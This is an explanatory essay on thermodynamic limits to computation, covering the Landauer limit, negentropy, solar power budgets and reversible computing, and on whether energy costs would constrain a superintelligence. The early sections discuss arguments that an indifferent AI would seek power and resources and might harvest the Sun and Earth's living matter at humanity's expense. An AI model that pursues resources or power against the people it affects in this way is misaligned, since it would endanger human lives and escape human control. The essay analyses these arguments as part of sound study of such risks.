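# Energy and error-correction costs as limits on what a superintelligence would do

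## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

Every system that computes, stores information or builds something uses energy. Chips give off heat, stored data picks up errors that need correcting, and machines wear out. Better engineering will reduce some of this energy use, but the laws of thermodynamics require the rest, so even a superintelligence could not avoid it. A superintelligence here means an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that is far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks.

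There are two quick arguments from physics about what a superintelligence would do. The first is that grand projects take so much energy and error correction that a sensible machine would keep its ambitions small. The second is that energy is so abundant that a superintelligence might have no reason to trouble people on Earth. Only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light falls on Earth, so a superintelligence that built a Dyson swarm (a very large number of collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light) would give up less than a billionth of its energy by letting Earth keep its share. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, attributes this second argument to "effective accelerationists", people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. He tries to refute it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare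 Earth a little sunlight*.

Both inferences leave out the same step.

### Cost, share and conduct

Suppose somebody argues that a superintelligence would not do X because X takes too much energy. This argument combines three claims that require different evidence.

- X takes a lot of energy in absolute terms. Physics and engineering settle this.
- X takes a large share of the agent's budget. To settle this, one also has to know how much energy the agent controls.
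- The agent will not do X. To settle this, one has to know what the agent wants and what else it could do with the same energy.

A household in a cold country might use about ten thousand kilowatt-hours to heat its house through the winter, probably more energy than it uses for anything else. The family heats the house anyway because they want to be warm. They could also keep a five-watt lamp burning all year in an empty shed for about 44 kilowatt-hours, less than half a percent of what the heating takes, but they don't, because they don't want the shed lit. Someone who tried to predict the family's choices only from how much energy each option takes would get both wrong.

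Yudkowsky gives the example of the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion and will not send a stranger $77, although that is about the same fraction of Arnault's wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could spend the $77 "if he wanted to", and Yudkowsky's point is that the outcome depends almost entirely on what Arnault wants and very little on how much he has. Yudkowsky uses this only against the argument that a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight because it has plenty of energy. The example equally weakens the argument that a superintelligence would not do something because it takes too much energy. If it wanted something badly enough, needing half the output of a star would not deter it.

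Resource requirements alone rule out an activity only when it needs more than the agent can ever get. Otherwise, physics determines how much energy and error correction the activity requires, but whether the agent does it also depends on its motives.

### Energy, entropy and what machines use up

Machines use up the orderliness of energy, not the energy itself, which no process creates or destroys. Physicists measure disorder as entropy, which reflects how many microscopic arrangements of a system would look the same from outside. With W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Entropy in bits is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the exact arrangement, and one bit equals k ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall.

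Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do useful work. For example, a litre of water at 80 °C on the shore of a lake at 20 °C gives up about 251 kilojoules as it cools to the lake's temperature. The lake is a heat bath, meaning that it is so large that absorbing this heat does not noticeably warm it. No engine can turn all 251 kilojoules into work, because the litre loses about 779 joules per kelvin of entropy as it cools and the lake has to gain at least as much. At the lake's temperature of 293 kelvin, gaining that much entropy means absorbing 779 × 293 joules of heat, or about 228 kilojoules. Only 23 kilojoules remain for work, though a colder lake would leave more. In symbols, the most work available is ΔU − TΔS, where ΔU and ΔS are the energy and entropy that the litre gives up and T is the temperature of the bath.

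Some systems store order without needing an external heat bath. If a litre of water at 80 °C and another at 20 °C are sealed in an insulated box, both end up at 50 °C, with the same total energy but about 36 joules per kelvin more entropy. A system's negentropy is the difference between the most entropy it could have with the same energy and the entropy it has now. The box's negentropy is about 3.8×10²⁴ bits before the temperatures even out.

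Erasing information uses up negentropy. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) explain this in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, a reply to the proposal that alien civilisations might be lying dormant until the universe is colder. They distinguish a bath, which is effectively infinite and has a temperature nobody controls, from a reservoir, which is a bounded store such as the box. An engine running between the hot and cold parts of a reservoir can drive a device that erases random bits from a memory and pushes their entropy into the colder part, until the temperatures match. Each bit erased uses one bit of negentropy, at any temperature. The distinction between bath and reservoir matters because, according to Bennett and colleagues, the dormancy proposal mistakenly treats all of a reservoir's energy as free energy.

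Erasing a random bit into a bath at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat (the Landauer limit), so the minimum energy depends on the surroundings. This is a reason to consider negentropy as well as energy. In *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*, Tkachenko (2025) derives a minimum energy for running a trained neural network once, then restates the result in negentropy as the more universal measure.

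Sunlight, too, is useful because of its low entropy. Earth sends back to space nearly as much energy as it receives, but the energy arrives as light from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin and leaves as infrared from a far cooler Earth, carrying away much more entropy than it brought. For a machine near room temperature, more than nine-tenths of the energy in direct sunlight is free energy, so the power of sunlight in watts is close to the rate at which it could do work.

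### Powers from a brain to a star

A watt is one joule per second. Five powers give the scale for everything that follows.

| Source or use | Power in watts | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain | about 20 | Textbook estimate |
| A human body | about 100 | Rounded estimate |
| All human energy use | about 2×10¹³ | Yearly statistics, averaged over the year |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | about 1.7×10¹⁷ | Calculation from measured values |
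| The Sun's output | about 3.8×10²⁶ | Measurement, rounded by convention |

The solar figures are based on the International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015), which sets the Sun's nominal output at 3.828×10²⁶ watts and the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance at 1,361 watts per square metre. Multiplying the strength of sunlight by the area of Earth's disc shows that Earth intercepts 1.74×10¹⁷ watts. Clouds, ice and the ground reflect some of this back into space. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), an average of 1.9×10¹³ watts.

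An amount of energy can be large in absolute terms and still be a small share of what is available. Human civilisation's entire energy supply is about one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's output. The bodies of eight billion people, at 100 watts each, use 800 gigawatts, roughly a twenty-fourth of civilisation's supply.

### What the energy could do instead

Even an activity that takes few resources has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of those resources, as judged by whoever is deciding. The online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies this to the 800 gigawatts. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* argues that an AI would spare that power only if it cared about the result more than about "every other thing it could achieve with 800 gigawatts". It also points out that most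 people don't give sugar to the nearest anthill, though they could easily afford to.

Some notation makes the role of cost exact. Let V(R) be the value an agent gets from spending resources R on everything except humans, and let u be the value it places on sparing them. If sparing them takes a share f of its resources, the agent does so when

u > V(R) − V((1 − f)R).

If V grows in proportion to resources, the right-hand side is f times V(R). With f at one in a billion, u has to exceed a billionth of the value of everything else the agent could get. If extra resources bring diminishing returns, an even weaker preference is enough. But for an indifferent AI, one that gives human survival no weight of its own, u is zero, so any loss on the right-hand side outweighs it, however small f is, unless keeping humans alive serves some other goal.

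The size of the share determines how weak a preference would be enough, but not whether the preference exists. People on opposite sides of the dispute over human survival mostly accept this arithmetic. Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, disagree about u. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* describes a truly indifferent AI that can harvest both the Sun and Earth's living matter, provided the living matter yields more energy than it takes to collect. Christiano, replying in the comments, guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, and concludes that even tiny preferences about humans would outweigh the gain.

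### Why most goals call for more resources

The right-hand side of that inequality is positive only if the agent has a use for more resources. A general argument that it would rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for a very wide range of final goals (the things an agent values for their own sake). Energy and matter are natural candidates. An AI built to search for prime numbers could use them to run more processors, and an AI built to protect a painting could use them to build better vaults. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds a drive towards efficiency. Improving how a system uses its resources takes resources once but brings benefits for as long as the system runs, so it is worth doing early. That is a reason to compare a superintelligence's plans with the limits of physics instead of with today's hardware.

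*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) proves a formal version of part of the idea. The agent maximises expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its position at any moment is the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If all the lotteries available in a weaker position lie strictly inside the set available in a stronger one, then every agent that cares about any difference between outcomes gets higher expected utility in the stronger position, whatever its goals. This is because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, and a non-constant linear function never reaches its maximum in the interior of a set.

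This result applies less strictly to real energy and matter. Tarsney grants that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that generic resources help with any goal, and that most real choices open some possibilities while closing others. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of an agent whose goals are unknown. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants the means to reach the few good ones, and these are different kinds of power. The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. People who worry about a superintelligence usually have that situation in mind, but it is an assumption about the world, not part of the theorem. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also works with randomly selected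 desires and finds narrower tendencies, including a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and a bias towards keeping one's present desires.

Even where resources would help an agent, it may not take them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would advance an agent's goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would advance many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. This example doesn't show that an AI would have similar scruples. An AI that is indifferent to humans lacks, by definition, any scruples that would protect them for their own sake, so in that case Thorstad's point bears mainly on how likely such an AI is to exist.

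Some goals don't give an agent a reason to keep seeking more resources. One sort is a goal that the agent can fully satisfy. A diver with a broken air supply will fight for oxygen but gives it no further thought on the surface, whereas most people would take more wealth if it were easy to get. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the book's companion, makes this comparison but is pessimistic about relying on such goals. An AI with many goals has a use for further resources if even one of them is unfinished. An AI can also use any amount of energy on a single small goal, such as painting a particular car red, if it keeps raising its confidence that the car is red or keeps building defences against anyone who might repaint it. A modest target is therefore enough only if the agent is also content with the certainty and protection it already has.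 A ceiling on utility isn't enough by itself either, since the utilities in Tarsney's theorem all have one and those agents still prefer the stronger position.

The other sort is a goal that counts expansion itself as bad. An AI might want distant stars left in their natural state, or might be averse to gaining power. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion could override any convergent goal, but argues that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals should think an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it, so the average tendency to seek power remains. That seems right for goals picked blindly, which is not how developers pick them, though how reliably training can instil such an aversion is a separate and unsettled question. The companion's argument about many goals also has a gap. It counts the chance that one of the goals is insatiable, but not the chance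 that another is an aversion or a fondness. An AI with messy preferences could want more of nearly everything and still leave one particular planet alone because of a preference about that planet.

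## What is the least energy that computing can use?

Almost any goal a superintelligence pursued would take computation, and the Landauer limit means that ordinary computers must use some energy to compute. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed the limit in 1961. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics in four steps.

### From the second law to the Landauer limit

Take the smallest possible memory, one that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, in a heat bath at temperature T.

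1. The memory has two equally likely arrangements, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Only one arrangement is then possible, so its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero. The memory has lost k ln 2.
3. The total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. A bath that absorbs heat Q at a steady temperature T gains entropy Q/T. So Q/T is at least k ln 2, and Q is at least kT ln 2.

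At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit releases at least about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The memory has the same energy before and after the erasure, so something outside it has to supply that much work.

The limit applies when the same procedure has to erase a bit whatever its value. If the bit is already known to be a 1, a procedure made for that case can turn it into a 0 using, in principle, no energy. Erasing an unknown bit is irreversible, because the result is 0 either way and nobody can recover the input from it. Ordinary logic gates lose information too. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs. A computer could avoid much of this energy use by working only in reversible steps, but the limit still applies to every random bit it erases.

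A thought experiment from 1929 leads to the same number. The physicist Leo Szilard imagined a box containing a single gas molecule. Someone who knows which half the molecule is in can slide a wall into the middle and let the molecule push it aside, which turns kT ln 2 of heat from the bath entirely into work. To repeat the cycle, they have to clear their record of where the molecule was. If clearing it took less than kT ln 2, the box would produce work indefinitely from a bath at a single temperature, which the second law forbids. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (De Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) traces this argument.

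### Testing the limit

A group in Lyon first tested the limit directly in 2012, using a one-bit memory made from a silica bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam alternating between two spots about a micrometre apart gave the bead two resting places, one for 0 and one for 1. As Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto explain in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015), they erased the bit by dimming the laser to lower the energy barrier between the spots, moving the sample so that the water dragged the bead towards 0, and then raising the barrier again. They calculated the heat released from the bead's recorded path and the known drag force. Slower erasures released less heat, and a curve fitted to the results levelled off at 0.72 kT, compared with a theoretical value of 0.693 kT.

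A weakness of that experiment was that the bead sometimes ended up on the wrong side, and an erasure that sometimes fails has a lower minimum energy (only 0.19 kT if it works four times in five). The group corrected for this only approximately, by averaging over the successful runs.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided the problem by using a computer to create the barrier. Every 10 milliseconds a camera located a fluorescent particle, the computer calculated the force the particle would feel there in a chosen energy landscape, and electrodes applied that force. This allowed a barrier high enough to prevent accidental hops. Erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work when extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles. As a control, the group lowered and raised the same barrier without tilting the landscape towards either side,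 so the particle could end up anywhere and no information was lost. That took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Because the particle went through nearly the same manipulations both times, the control ties the extra work to the loss of information.

Both experiments used objects that obey classical physics. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) tested a more general relation between entropy and heat on two linked clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms. They cut the link, treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment, and tracked how entropy and energy changed in each. The measurements agreed with quantum field theory. This supports the reasoning behind the limit, but the experiment didn't erase any bits, so it provides little evidence about the figure of kT ln 2.

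### Speed and accuracy cost extra

The limit holds for infinitely slow erasure. If friction dominates the memory's motion, as it does for a bead in water, and the memory has settled down by the end, the least average work for an erasure that lasts a time τ is

W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ).

B is comparable to the time the bead would take to drift from one resting place to the other unaided. For the Lyon bead, B was about 8 seconds, so an erasure lasting 10 seconds released about 1.5 kT of heat, roughly twice the limit.

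That would be impractical for a computer, but B depends on the device. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) replaced the bead with a tiny vibrating beam in air, which serves as a memory with little friction. Their fitted B is about 4 milliseconds, some two thousand times shorter than the bead's. They also found that the formula breaks down when an erasure is too fast for heat to escape during it. The memory then warms up, and even an ideal procedure needs at least kT instead of 0.69 kT. Faster erasure still takes more work, but the increase is less steep than the formula predicts, provided that the procedure suits the device. For an erasure lasting one swing of the beam, a procedure found by machine learning took a quarter of the work of the standard one.

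Accuracy can take more energy than speed. In *Balancing Error and Dissipation in Computing*, Riechers, Boyd and colleagues (2019) studied devices whose control signal looks the same when played backwards, like the clock voltage that drives a microprocessor. In such a device, a change that releases heat Q is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the reverse change. So if the device turns 1 into 0 almost every time, but 0 into 1 with a probability of only ε, it must release at least kT ln(1/ε) of heat when it turns 1 into 0. If ε is 10⁻¹⁵, this is 34.5 kT. A bit that is already 0 doesn't have to release this heat, so the average for a random bit is about 17 kT, or 25 times the Landauer limit.

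This extra energy grows slowly as errors become rarer, since making them a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 kT for each bit that changes. It may also be avoidable. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) suggests that signals that differ when played backwards could allow more efficient computing, as long as producing them doesn't use up the energy saved.

Hasegawa (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Classifiers*, finds a similar trade-off for a simple machine that sorts inputs into two classes by jumping randomly between states at fixed rates. If the machine produces no entropy and bases its answer on its final state, it is no more accurate than random guessing. These results don't imply that accurate computing takes a lot of energy by the standards of today's chips, which use far more than 25 times the limit.

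### How far today's chips are from the limit

Published figures for the gap differ widely. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) says that modern computers use a billion times the minimum energy. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a thousand to a million times for one switching of a logic gate, but 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times for producing one token (a word or part of a word) with a language model. The figures differ mostly because they count different things. Producing one token takes around 10¹² arithmetic operations, each involving many gates. The per-token figure compares the energy used for all of that arithmetic with the minimum for the few bits in the finished token, as if none of the arithmetic were necessary.

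*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) collects efficiency figures for recent hardware and the brain. Converting them into joules gives a rough ranking.

| What is counted | Joules | Multiple of the limit at 300 K | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit erased at the limit | 2.9×10⁻²¹ | 1 | Second law |
| One bit erased with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ and a reversible-looking signal | 7×10⁻²⁰ | 25 | Calculated from Riechers and colleagues |
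| One switching of a logic gate | 3×10⁻¹⁸ to 3×10⁻¹⁵ | 10³ to 10⁶ | *Photons = Tokens* |
| One "operation" in a human brain | 2×10⁻¹⁶ to 2×10⁻¹⁴ | 7×10⁴ to 7×10⁶ | Estimate in Sharma |
| One four-bit operation on Nvidia's R200 chip | 4×10⁻¹⁴ | 1.4×10⁷ | Advertised peak, in Sharma |
| One operation in sustained AI work | 10⁻¹² | 3.5×10⁸ | Estimate in Sharma |

The last three rows are not strictly comparable with the first three, because one arithmetic operation changes many bits. The brain's row is the least certain, since neuroscientists don't agree on what counts as an operation. Still, present chips clearly use far more energy than the limit requires.

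Large AI systems make up for their poor efficiency by using more power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first. As of November 2026, its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, which is about the power used by 52 million human brains and about 1/18,000 of humanity's energy supply. At the Landauer limit, the same power could erase 3.6×10²⁹ bits a second.

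### What the whole Sun could pay for

Suppose that a Dyson swarm captured all of the Sun's 3.8×10²⁶ watts and spent it on erasing bits at 300 kelvin. Dividing by 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules gives 1.3×10⁴⁷ bits a second. (This treats sunlight as pure free energy, which overstates the rate by less than a tenth.)

The swarm also has to get rid of the heat as fast as the light comes in. A perfectly black surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67×10⁻⁸, so at 300 kelvin each square metre gets rid of 459 watts. If the radiators form a sphere that radiates outwards, and L is the Sun's output, the radius R follows from

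4πR²σT⁴ = L.

R is then about 1.7 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun), a little beyond the orbit of Mars.

If the swarm ran at 30 kelvin, each erasure would take a tenth as much energy, so the rate would rise to 1.3×10⁴⁸ bits a second. But each square metre would radiate a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the sphere would need ten thousand times the area and a hundred times the radius. That radius is about 170 astronomical units, while Neptune orbits at about 30. If the radiators weighed one gram per square metre, the warm sphere would need slightly less mass than the dwarf planet Ceres has, and the cold one would need about 1.4 times the mass of Earth. Signals would take half an hour to cross the warm sphere and two days to cross the cold one.

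So cold computing saves energy but takes more area, material and time. An agent with a fixed area of radiator would want to run hot, because the rate of erasure that each square metre can support grows as the cube of the temperature. With the same radiators, cooling from 300 kelvin to 30 would cut that rate a thousandfold.

Refrigerating a computer doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Suppose that a computer at 30 kelvin sheds its heat through radiators at 300 kelvin. Each erasure releases a tenth as much heat as it would at 300 kelvin, but an ideal refrigerator must do work equal to nine times that heat to pump it up to the radiators' temperature. The total is the same as the energy needed for an erasure at 300 kelvin. The minimum therefore depends on the temperature at which the heat finally leaves. Without refrigeration, that temperature can't be lower than the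 sky's, which is about 2.7 kelvin and falling very slowly.

The astronomers Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and their colleagues studied a similar compromise for a computer made of tiny devices, assembled from the dust that an old, swollen star sheds in large amounts. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), the best design has a radius of 220 astronomical units, a temperature of 150 to 200 kelvin and about the mass of Earth, and handles at most 3×10⁵⁰ bits a second. The star's wind would keep carrying the material away, so the computer would need rebuilding about every 300 years.

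### Could energy use prevent superintelligence?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on current computer architectures, because it would use far more energy than any industrial country has. (Their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, went further and said that energy use "will prevent" it.) They multiply four numbers:

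power needed = power of one brain × f × G × s.

The paper multiplies the brain's power use, which it puts at 12 watts, by three factors. The first, f, is how many times more energy a computer needs to do the same work as a brain, and the paper sets it at 2.7×10¹³. The second, G, is the number of humans whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, set at eight billion. The third, s, is how far the machine has to surpass them, set at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8×10²⁴ watts. With G set to one, it is still about 10¹⁵ watts, around fifty times humanity's energy supply.

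Nearly everything depends on f, which they take from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in ten million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. They scale this up to a whole human brain and compare it with 12 watts. (Their stated inputs actually give an f about four times smaller than the one they use, which makes little difference to a number this large.)

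f measures the energy needed to simulate a brain's biology, which can be far more than the energy needed to do what the brain does. A laptop, for example, uses far more energy to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator than to add two numbers itself. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would involve about 4×10²³ arithmetic operations for each second of thought, if the supercomputer kept up its stated speed throughout. At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows a 12-watt brain to erase only about 4×10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erased even one bit, the brain would be erasing a hundred times more bits than the limit allows, so it evidently isn't doing that arithmetic.

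Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure and that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of a thousand. But they maintain that the machine would have to do as much computation as the brain, with similar complexity, and that simplified artificial neurons wouldn't be enough. Their reply depends on this claim, which they mostly assume rather than show.

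Other estimates of f are much lower. Sharma puts the brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second on about 20 watts, and sustained AI work at 10¹² operations per joule, which makes f between 50 and 5,000. On those figures, a system with three times the capacity of one brain would need 3 to 300 kilowatts, and New Carlisle could power at least thousands of them. Three times the capacity of all eight billion human brains would take between one and 130 times the world's energy supply, so Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion holds only for the most demanding version of their target and only at present efficiency. These are estimates of capacity, because matching a brain's operations doesn't guarantee matching its abilities.

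Comparing the energy used per task avoids the need to count operations. *Photons = Tokens* cites measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, so a thousand tokens of text take between 360 and 7,200 joules. A person who spends half an hour writing that much uses about 36,000 joules in the brain alone. This comparison leaves out the energy for training the model and for any hidden reasoning it does first, and it doesn't account for differences in the quality of the text. But it is very hard to reconcile with the claim that a machine needs 2.7×10¹³ times as much energy as a brain for the same work.

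Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware gets about 40% more efficient each year. At that rate, a 50- to 5,000-fold gap would close in roughly 12 to 25 years, and a 2.7×10¹³-fold gap in about 90. The trend may not last that long. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that energy per operation has fallen from about 100 joules in the 1940s to around 10⁻¹² joules today, but that progress is slowing as chips approach a floor of roughly 10⁻¹³ joules. That floor applies to CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips, and is still tens of millions of times the Landauer limit. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) sets a target of 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ joules for devices that would replace CMOS, but nobody yet knows whether engineers will reach it at scale.

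The brain is better evidence than any trend because it already works. At 20 watts each, the equivalent of 24 billion brains would need 480 gigawatts, about 2.5% of the power that humanity uses now. Stiefel and Coggan's largest figure is 2% of the Sun's output. Even if it were right, it would rule out only a superintelligence confined to Earth, not one with a Dyson swarm.

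## Can reversible computing avoid that cost?

In principle, a computer can avoid nearly all of that energy use through reversible computing, which uses only steps the machine can undo. The machine still uses energy to erase whatever it finally throws away, and its parts lose energy to effects such as electrical resistance, though usually less the slower they run. Avoiding erasure also takes extra memory and steps.

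According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, Landauer considered a machine that never deletes anything but gave up the idea because a record of every step would soon fill its memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM and later the first author of the reply to the dormancy proposal, found a way to clear those records reversibly.

### Bennett's method in five gates

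Bennett's method, uncomputation, runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear the working memory. A small circuit with two kinds of gate can demonstrate this. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two other bits are both 1, and a controlled-NOT gate flips one bit if one other bit is 1. Applying either gate a second time undoes the first.

Suppose that a machine has to work out whether three input bits, a, b and c, are all 1. It has two blank working bits, w and x, and a blank answer bit, r. If the inputs are in fact all 1, the circuit runs like this:

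| Step | Gate | w | x | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Compute | Flip w if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Compute | Flip x if w and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Copy | Flip r if x is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Run backwards | Flip x if w and c are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Run backwards | Flip w if a and b are both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Step 4 undoes step 2 and step 5 undoes step 1, so w and x end at 0 for any inputs. With inputs 1, 1 and 0, for example, step 1 sets w to 1, the next three steps change nothing, and step 5 sets w back to 0.

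A conventional machine would simply erase w and x. The reversible machine still has a, b and c, and these determine what w and x hold, so it can clear both without losing any information. (A designer could shorten this circuit by writing the result of step 2 straight into r, but Bennett's recipe works for any calculation.)

The answer remains at the end of the computation, and reusing the bit that stores it means erasing that bit. So the minimum energy depends on how much information the machine eventually discards, not on how many steps it takes. A search through a trillion numbers that ends in a yes or a no could, in principle, require erasing only one bit. Data from outside is harder to remove because the machine can't reverse the events that produced it. For example, it has to keep or erase camera footage of a street.

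### The price in memory and time

Bennett's original method takes about twice as many steps as the plain calculation. It also keeps every intermediate state until the backward run, so its memory grows with the length of the calculation. In 1989 Bennett published a compromise that needs far less memory but repeats some of the work. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) analyses this compromise as a pebble game.

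The board is a row of squares numbered from 0 to n, one for each successive state of the calculation. A pebble on square 5 means the machine has a saved copy of state 5. A permanent pebble on square 0 represents the input, and the player has S pebbles for the other squares. The player may place or remove a pebble only if the previous square has one, because the machine needs state 4 to compute or uncompute state 5. To win, the player must finish with only one of the S pebbles on the board, on square n. The machine then holds only the input and the answer.

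Three pebbles are enough to win on four squares, in nine moves: place 1, place 2, remove 1, place 3, place 4, remove 3, place 1, remove 2, remove 1. The player removes the pebble on square 1 early to use it further along, but later has to put a pebble back there to remove the one on square 2. A computation that uses less memory has to repeat work in the same way.

With S pebbles, the player can win on a board of at most 2^(S−1) squares. Each extra pebble therefore doubles the maximum board length, but winning on that longer board takes nearly three times as many moves. With the minimum number of pebbles, boards of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 squares need at least 1, 3, 9, 25 and 71 moves.

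A machine with more memory than the minimum can avoid most of this repetition. The general form of Bennett's method divides a calculation into k segments, each of those into k smaller ones, and so on through h levels. It covers k^h steps in (2k−1)^h moves, using h(k−1)+1 saved states. For a calculation of a million steps, this gives the following choices.

| Division of the calculation | Saved states | Moves per useful step |
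|---|---|---|
| 20 levels of 2 (slightly over a million steps) | 21 | 3,325 |
| 6 levels of 10 | 55 | 47 |
| 3 levels of 100 | 298 | 7.9 |
| 2 levels of 1,000 | 1,999 | 4.0 |
| 1 level of 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 |

A few hundred saved states reduce the overhead from thousands of moves per step to about eight. Storing them still takes a lot of memory in a large system, because each one is a copy of everything the machine is working on. The game may overstate the overhead for some calculations, because it doesn't account for parts that can advance independently of one another.

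### When erasing takes less energy

Reversible steps use energy in a real machine, so counting moves is not enough. Thumann and Soloveichik therefore assign one unit of energy to each reversible move and also let the player erase any saved state except the final answer, whether or not the square before it has a pebble. Each erasure uses λ units. Allowing erasure removes the limit on the length of the calculation, and the problem becomes finding the schedule that uses the least energy.

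Thumann and Soloveichik prove that, for a long calculation, a repeating pattern is best. The machine computes a block of a fixed number of steps, cleans up reversibly behind itself, and then erases the one saved state from which the block started. If an erasure takes less energy than a reversible move (λ below 1), the best block is a single step, so the machine should erase every old state immediately, and extra memory saves no energy.

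Suppose a machine can hold four saved states and each erasure takes 8 units of energy. One saved state must mark the start of the block, leaving three to work with, so a block can be at most four steps long. The nine moves listed above carry the machine four steps forward and clear everything in between. One erasure then removes the old starting state, and the new state becomes the start of the next block. Each block takes 9 + 8 = 17 units of energy, or 4.25 units per step.

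Shorter blocks do worse when λ is 8. A three-step block needs five reversible moves and one erasure, which is 4.33 units per step. Two-step blocks take 5.5 units per step, and erasing after every step takes 9. Three-step blocks are only slightly worse than four-step blocks, and they are the better choice when λ is between 1 and 7.

A machine that avoids every avoidable erasure can use more energy than one that erases everything. Thumann and Soloveichik find this for eight saved states when the erasure energy is set to 5 in their model, because with so little memory the machine has to repeat a lot of work. Their theorem is exact, but it describes an idealised machine. The theorem assumes that every saved state has the same size and random contents, that every move of a given kind takes the same energy, and that storing bits, moving data and running the clock take no energy.

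### Friction and the trade of speed for energy

Most of the energy lost in a reversible step on an electronic chip is lost to a form of friction. A chip represents a bit as charge on a capacitor. Conventional circuits connect the capacitor directly to a supply at the full voltage V, which turns ½CV² into heat, where C is the capacitance. Slowing the input doesn't reduce this loss, and the circuit later drains the stored charge to ground instead of recovering it.

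An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually instead. If the rise takes a time t, the charge CV flows as a current of CV/t. A current I in a wire of resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so the total over the whole rise is

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV².

Raising the voltage over twice as long halves the heat. When the voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply, which can reuse it.

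Real transistors limit how much energy running more slowly can save. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), which describes a tool for converting ordinary circuits into adiabatic ones, adds two terms to the formula: a fixed loss that doesn't depend on speed, and leakage, which grows with the time each step takes. Beyond some point, running more slowly therefore uses more energy.

Thornton also explains why reversibility matters to engineers long before they get near the Landauer limit. When an adiabatic gate erases a bit, the charge has no path back to the supply, so the circuit loses its full switching energy, about a million times the Landauer limit.

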